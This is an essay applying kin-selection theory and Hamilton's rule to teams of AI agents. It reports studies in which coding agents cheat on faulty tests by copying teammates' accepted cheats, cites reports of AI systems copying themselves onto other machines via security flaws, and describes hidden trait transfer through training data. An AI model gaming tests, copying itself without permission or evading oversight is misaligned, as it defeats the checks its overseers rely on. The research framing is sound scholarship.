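Relatedness is r = (Q − q)/(1 − q), where Q is the chance that two group-mates match and q is the chance that two random agents match. The formula for plasmids in biofilms has the same form. Suppose two models are equally common, so that q is 0.5, and teammates run on the same model 90 per cent of the time, so that Q is 0.9. Then r = (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

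Teammates can often run the same model and still have a relatedness of zero. If one model runs 90 per cent of all agents, another runs the rest and teams form at random, two teammates have an 82 per cent chance of running the same model, and so do two strangers. If every agent runs the same model, the chance of a match is 1 for both teammates (Q) and strangers (q), and the formula gives 0/0. Relatedness is then undefined because the weights don't vary, which leaves no differences for selection to act on.

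The agents may still differ in their prompts (the written instructions they receive) or memories. *Individuality Through Ecology* describes relatedness as the bias of altruists towards interacting with other altruists, so relatedness between agents depends on whether they share whatever makes them help. It can therefore be different for weights than for prompts, just as it can differ between a bacterium's chromosome and its plasmids.

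### What selection would need

Relatedness (r) can predict whether helping spreads only if agents differ in a trait that makes them help and later agents inherit that trait. How well an agent does must also affect how many later agents inherit its trait.

Suppose an operator runs many teams of agents on a single model and gives each agent one of two prompts. Agents with one prompt check their teammates' code, which lowers the checker's score by 1 point and raises its teammates' scores by 3 points in total. After each round, the operator copies prompts in proportion to the scores of the agents that used them. By Hamilton's rule, the helping prompt spreads if 3r > 1, where r is relatedness at the prompt. If teams form at random, r is zero and the helping prompt disappears, even though all the agents have the same weights. It spreads if all members of each team share a prompt, because r is then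 1.

The operator can also change the result by changing the scoring. If every agent receives its team's total score, a helper adds 2 points to its own score, so helping spreads even when r is zero. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) likewise treats fitness as under human control, at least at first, because humans decide which AI systems get computing power.

Designers can write relatedness into an agent's goals. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025), agents have artificial genes, and each agent's reward includes the rewards of others in proportion to their genetic similarity. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) defines relatedness by agents' tasks and goals, and replaces reproduction with productivity. Relatedness affects helping in these systems because the designers built it into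 how agents value outcomes, so the systems are not evidence that kin selection would produce helping by itself.

Better evidence comes from programs that reproduce. In *Exploring Evolved Multicellular Life Histories in a Open-Ended Digital Evolution System*, Moreno and Ofria (2021) put self-replicating programs on a grid, each acting as a cell. A cell could spend resources to place a daughter on a neighbouring square, destroying any cell already there. The parent could keep the daughter in its group or expel it to found a new group.

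The programs came to share more resources with members of their own group than with unrelated neighbours, even when the researchers excluded immediate relatives. Cells inside a group also reproduced less than those at its edge, which spared their neighbours. In two strains, some cells destroyed themselves, accounting for 2 per cent of all deaths in one strain and 15 per cent in the other. The researchers had built in the ability to recognise group members, so the experiment doesn't show how kin recognition begins. But these groups are fraternal in Queller's full sense, because the programs that helped could leave more copies of themselves through their kin.

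Today's language models mostly lack this connection between behaviour and copying. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that a deployed model's future spread doesn't depend on how successfully it deceives anyone, and the same reasoning applies to how much one instance helps another. Developers do select among models and prompts, but Boudry compares this to domestication because people set the tests and control reproduction.

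*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) warns that breeding can also go wrong, since breeders see only how a system behaves and may miss rare, catastrophic failures. It also cites reports that AI systems have replicated without explicit prompting and copied themselves onto other machines by exploiting security flaws. Müller and colleagues describe this as "not yet a consequence of evolution", but think it could lead to selection outside human control. If such copies varied and competed, relatedness among them would start to matter. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) calls for measurable criteria for when a deployed system has reached that point.

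### Superorganisms of copies

The idea that copies of a program might cooperate like social insects predates today's language models. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) considered emulations, hypothetical programs that imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do a person's job. Shulman argued that competition would favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

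Much of their advantage would come from deleting copies. An owner could save an emulation when it is most alert, start a copy for each short job and delete the copy afterwards. Researchers could try different kinds of training on thousands of copies, keep the best and delete the rest. In a competitive market, wages would fall to the cost of running an emulation, so even a modestly more productive lineage could outbid the others for hardware.

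Deletion would also keep the copies' aims the same. Copies with different experiences might come to want different things, but these changes could not build up if every job started from the same saved state. A single-cell bottleneck has a similar effect in animals, although it still passes on any mutation in the founding cell. According to a 2010 seminar abstract from the Oxford Martin School, Shulman extended the argument from emulations to intelligent programs in general.

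Shulman's superorganisms do not depend on Hamilton's rule. Copies might accept deletion because they regard another copy as a continuation of themselves, or because they value a cause more than their own survival, as some soldiers do. Shulman's argument also starts with human minds, which already have a strong desire to live. If Boudry is right that language models have no such desire, an instance that stops at the end of a task sacrifices nothing. It would have left no copies anyway, so the cost in Hamilton's rule is zero and there is no altruism to explain.

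The market part of the argument applies better to present systems, since a company has reason to run more copies of a model that earns more. But customers pay for help with their own tasks, so the market favours models that serve users. It favours models that help their own copies only where doing so improves the service.

### Cooperation between copies

Agents might cooperate with their copies for a reason unrelated to selection. Kundu and colleagues had nine models play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Before choosing, each model received a score from 0 to 100 per cent for its similarity to the other player.

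Six of the nine models always defected at a score of 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80 per cent, where it did so 70 per cent of the time, and never cooperated at the highest scores. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly at every score. In their written reasoning, the models rarely mentioned the other player's welfare. They mostly sought their own advantage, and as the score rose, they more often reasoned that a similar player would make the same choice.

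Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone cooperator gets nothing. A player expects the other to make the same choice with probability s and otherwise to defect. Cooperating then earns 3s points on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better if s is above 1/3. Philosophers dispute this reasoning because one player's choice does not cause the other's.

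Kinship works differently, because relatedness (r) measures similarity above the average. If all pairs of agents matched 90 per cent of the time, r would be zero, but players who reasoned as above would still cooperate. The total amount of similarity also matters when agents check each other's work. If three reviewers each miss 10 per cent of faults, all three will miss the same fault 0.1 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, but 10 per cent of the time if they always make the same mistakes. Kundu and colleagues cite evidence that models from different companies make similar errors, so a mixed team may provide less protection than its variety suggests.

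Gemini and Claude responded to the similarity scores in these games even when the scores were random noise. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, found that four models changed how much they contributed to a shared pot when told that they were playing against themselves rather than "another AI agent". Kundu and colleagues also cite a study in which cooperation depended on whether models expected the other player to reason as they did, not on whether it was the same model.

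Copies of the same model don't necessarily cooperate with each other. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), 25 models played against each other and some fixed strategies, and their rates of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent. Two copies of the least cooperative model would probably defect against each other most of the time, so a team of different models could easily cooperate more than a team of copies.

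### How cheating spreads among agents

Vaid studied cheating in teams of agents that wrote code. Each programming problem came with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade agents to write code specially to pass the tests, and told them to report any task they could not complete. Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Among those that saw a cheat labelled "accepted" in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

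In slime moulds, a destructive cheat can spread only by leaving more spores than its neighbours, and high relatedness prevents this. Among agents, cheating spread by imitation rather than reproduction. Identical weights did not protect the agents, and may have made them all vulnerable to the same bad example.

In the networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent of agents over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. What the agents had seen can explain who cheated, but differences in weights cannot, because all of them ran on gpt-5.6-luna. Warnings from honest agents kept the final figure to 12 per cent, so some agents could restrain others with the same weights.

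Whether sharing a model helped the cheating to spread is less clear, because Vaid did not compare teams of one model with mixed teams. Several results suggest that it was not essential:

- Accepted cheats also spread to every other OpenAI model tested and to two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.
- Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time.
- All 84 agents copied a cheat when the record gave it as a teammate's work, but only 72 of 84 did when it gave the same cheat as their own earlier attempt.

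Another comparison suggests the opposite. In it, 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat that an agent had written, but only 11 of 84 copied one the experimenters had written. Models may find code like their own easier to follow, or the two sets of cheats may have differed in some other way. Giving the same record to single-model and mixed teams would be a better test.

Memory had a clearer effect. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 per cent of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh instance took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell to 39 per cent. The new instance had the same weights, so most of the tendency to cheat again was in the conversation.

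Sharing a base model affects whether a trait can pass from one model to another through training. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait by training on another model's output, even when the output seems unrelated to the trait. For example, a model that favoured owls generated lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists came to favour owls too. This worked only if the two models shared a base, meaning they had started from the same or nearly the same weights. Transmission therefore required common descent, but unlike in kin selection, the trait did not have to benefit any model to spread.

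### Humans and AI as partners

Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, considers a union of humans and AI, which would be egalitarian because the partners are different kinds of things. He thinks a fraternal transition among humans is very improbable because societies don't produce offspring societies the way beehives produce new hives, and because individuals would have strong reasons to break any burdensome rules that held such groups together.

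On Rainey's account, a human–AI transition would need only a simple rule of inheritance, which society would supply as an ecological scaffold. Suppose every person had to carry an AI device, and parents had to copy its contents to a new device for each child. Children would inherit both their parents' genes and software shaped by their parents' lives. If some combinations of person and AI led to more children than others, selection could act on the combination and make the partners more dependent on each other.

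Rainey supports the general idea with an experiment on mixtures of red and green bacteria. Every 48 hours, the researchers kept the 30 of 60 communities closest to an equal mixture and used each to start two new ones. Both colours persisted for 35 rounds, whereas the faster-growing green strain took over when the researchers chose communities at random. The experiment shows that selection can preserve a mixture, but it doesn't show that unlike partners will merge, because the two strains differed only in the colour gene.

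One objection is that hammers also affect people's survival, improve over time and get passed on. Rainey replies that a hammer barely responds to its user, whereas AI can learn from a person and react at once, so person and AI can adapt to each other quickly. This explains why AI might change faster than a hammer, but either would still have to be inherited reliably to become part of a new individual.

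Reliable inheritance may be hard to maintain. Companies replace their models many times in a human generation. An update can reach every family at once and erase the differences between them, as a common pool of microbes does between hosts. Rainey's rule provides vertical transmission, but software also moves horizontally with ease. If software that worked well for one family spread to strangers, its success would no longer depend on that family's children.

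Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, accepts that current language models persist through retraining and updates without reproducing independently. They may change how selection acts on humans, but this alone does not create a lineage of human–AI pairs. One could arise if AI systems began to reproduce and then formed partnerships with humans, which would be an ordinary egalitarian transition. It could also arise if AI became part of what parents pass on to their children. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition, because humans made the new partner themselves.

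Rainey also suggests that businesses could become units that reproduce. If a company's routines, knowledge and training methods were all in its AI system, someone could copy the system to a new site and recruit new people to work with it. The new business would resemble its parent, and competition could favour the businesses that reproduced most reliably. The people would be replaceable members of the business, and its inherited traits would be stored in the software.

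### Five questions in place of one label

Biologists who know that a group is clonal can infer that its members share their genes and most of their interests, that outsiders are rare, and that the group's offspring inherit the same genes. For a group of AI agents, the equivalent of each property has to be checked separately.

| | One model, one task | Different models, one task | One model, different users |
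|---|---|---|---|
| Do the agents share weights? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Do they share goals? | Usually | Usually | Often not |
| Do they share memory? | If they use a common record | If they use a common record | Usually not |
| How does the group form? | An operator starts copies | An operator combines models | Users' agents meet |
| What is copied onward? | Whatever the operator keeps, such as prompts or notes | Whatever the operator keeps | Often nothing from the meeting |

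Agents that share weights will probably have similar abilities and make similar mistakes. Whether they share goals is a better guide to conflict than whether they share weights, since two instances of one model may bargain against each other, and two different models may work for the same employer. A cheat or a useful method can spread among agents that share memory. How the group forms determines whether agents with other goals can enter.

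The answer to the last question determines whether evolutionary theory applies at all. If an operator discards everything when a task ends, the agents may cooperate or cheat, but neither behavior can spread by selection. If the operator keeps the prompts of the highest-scoring agents, relatedness at those prompts can help predict whether helping spreads. If agents copy themselves without permission, the relevant relatedness is at whatever they copy, which might be the weights, the instructions or both.
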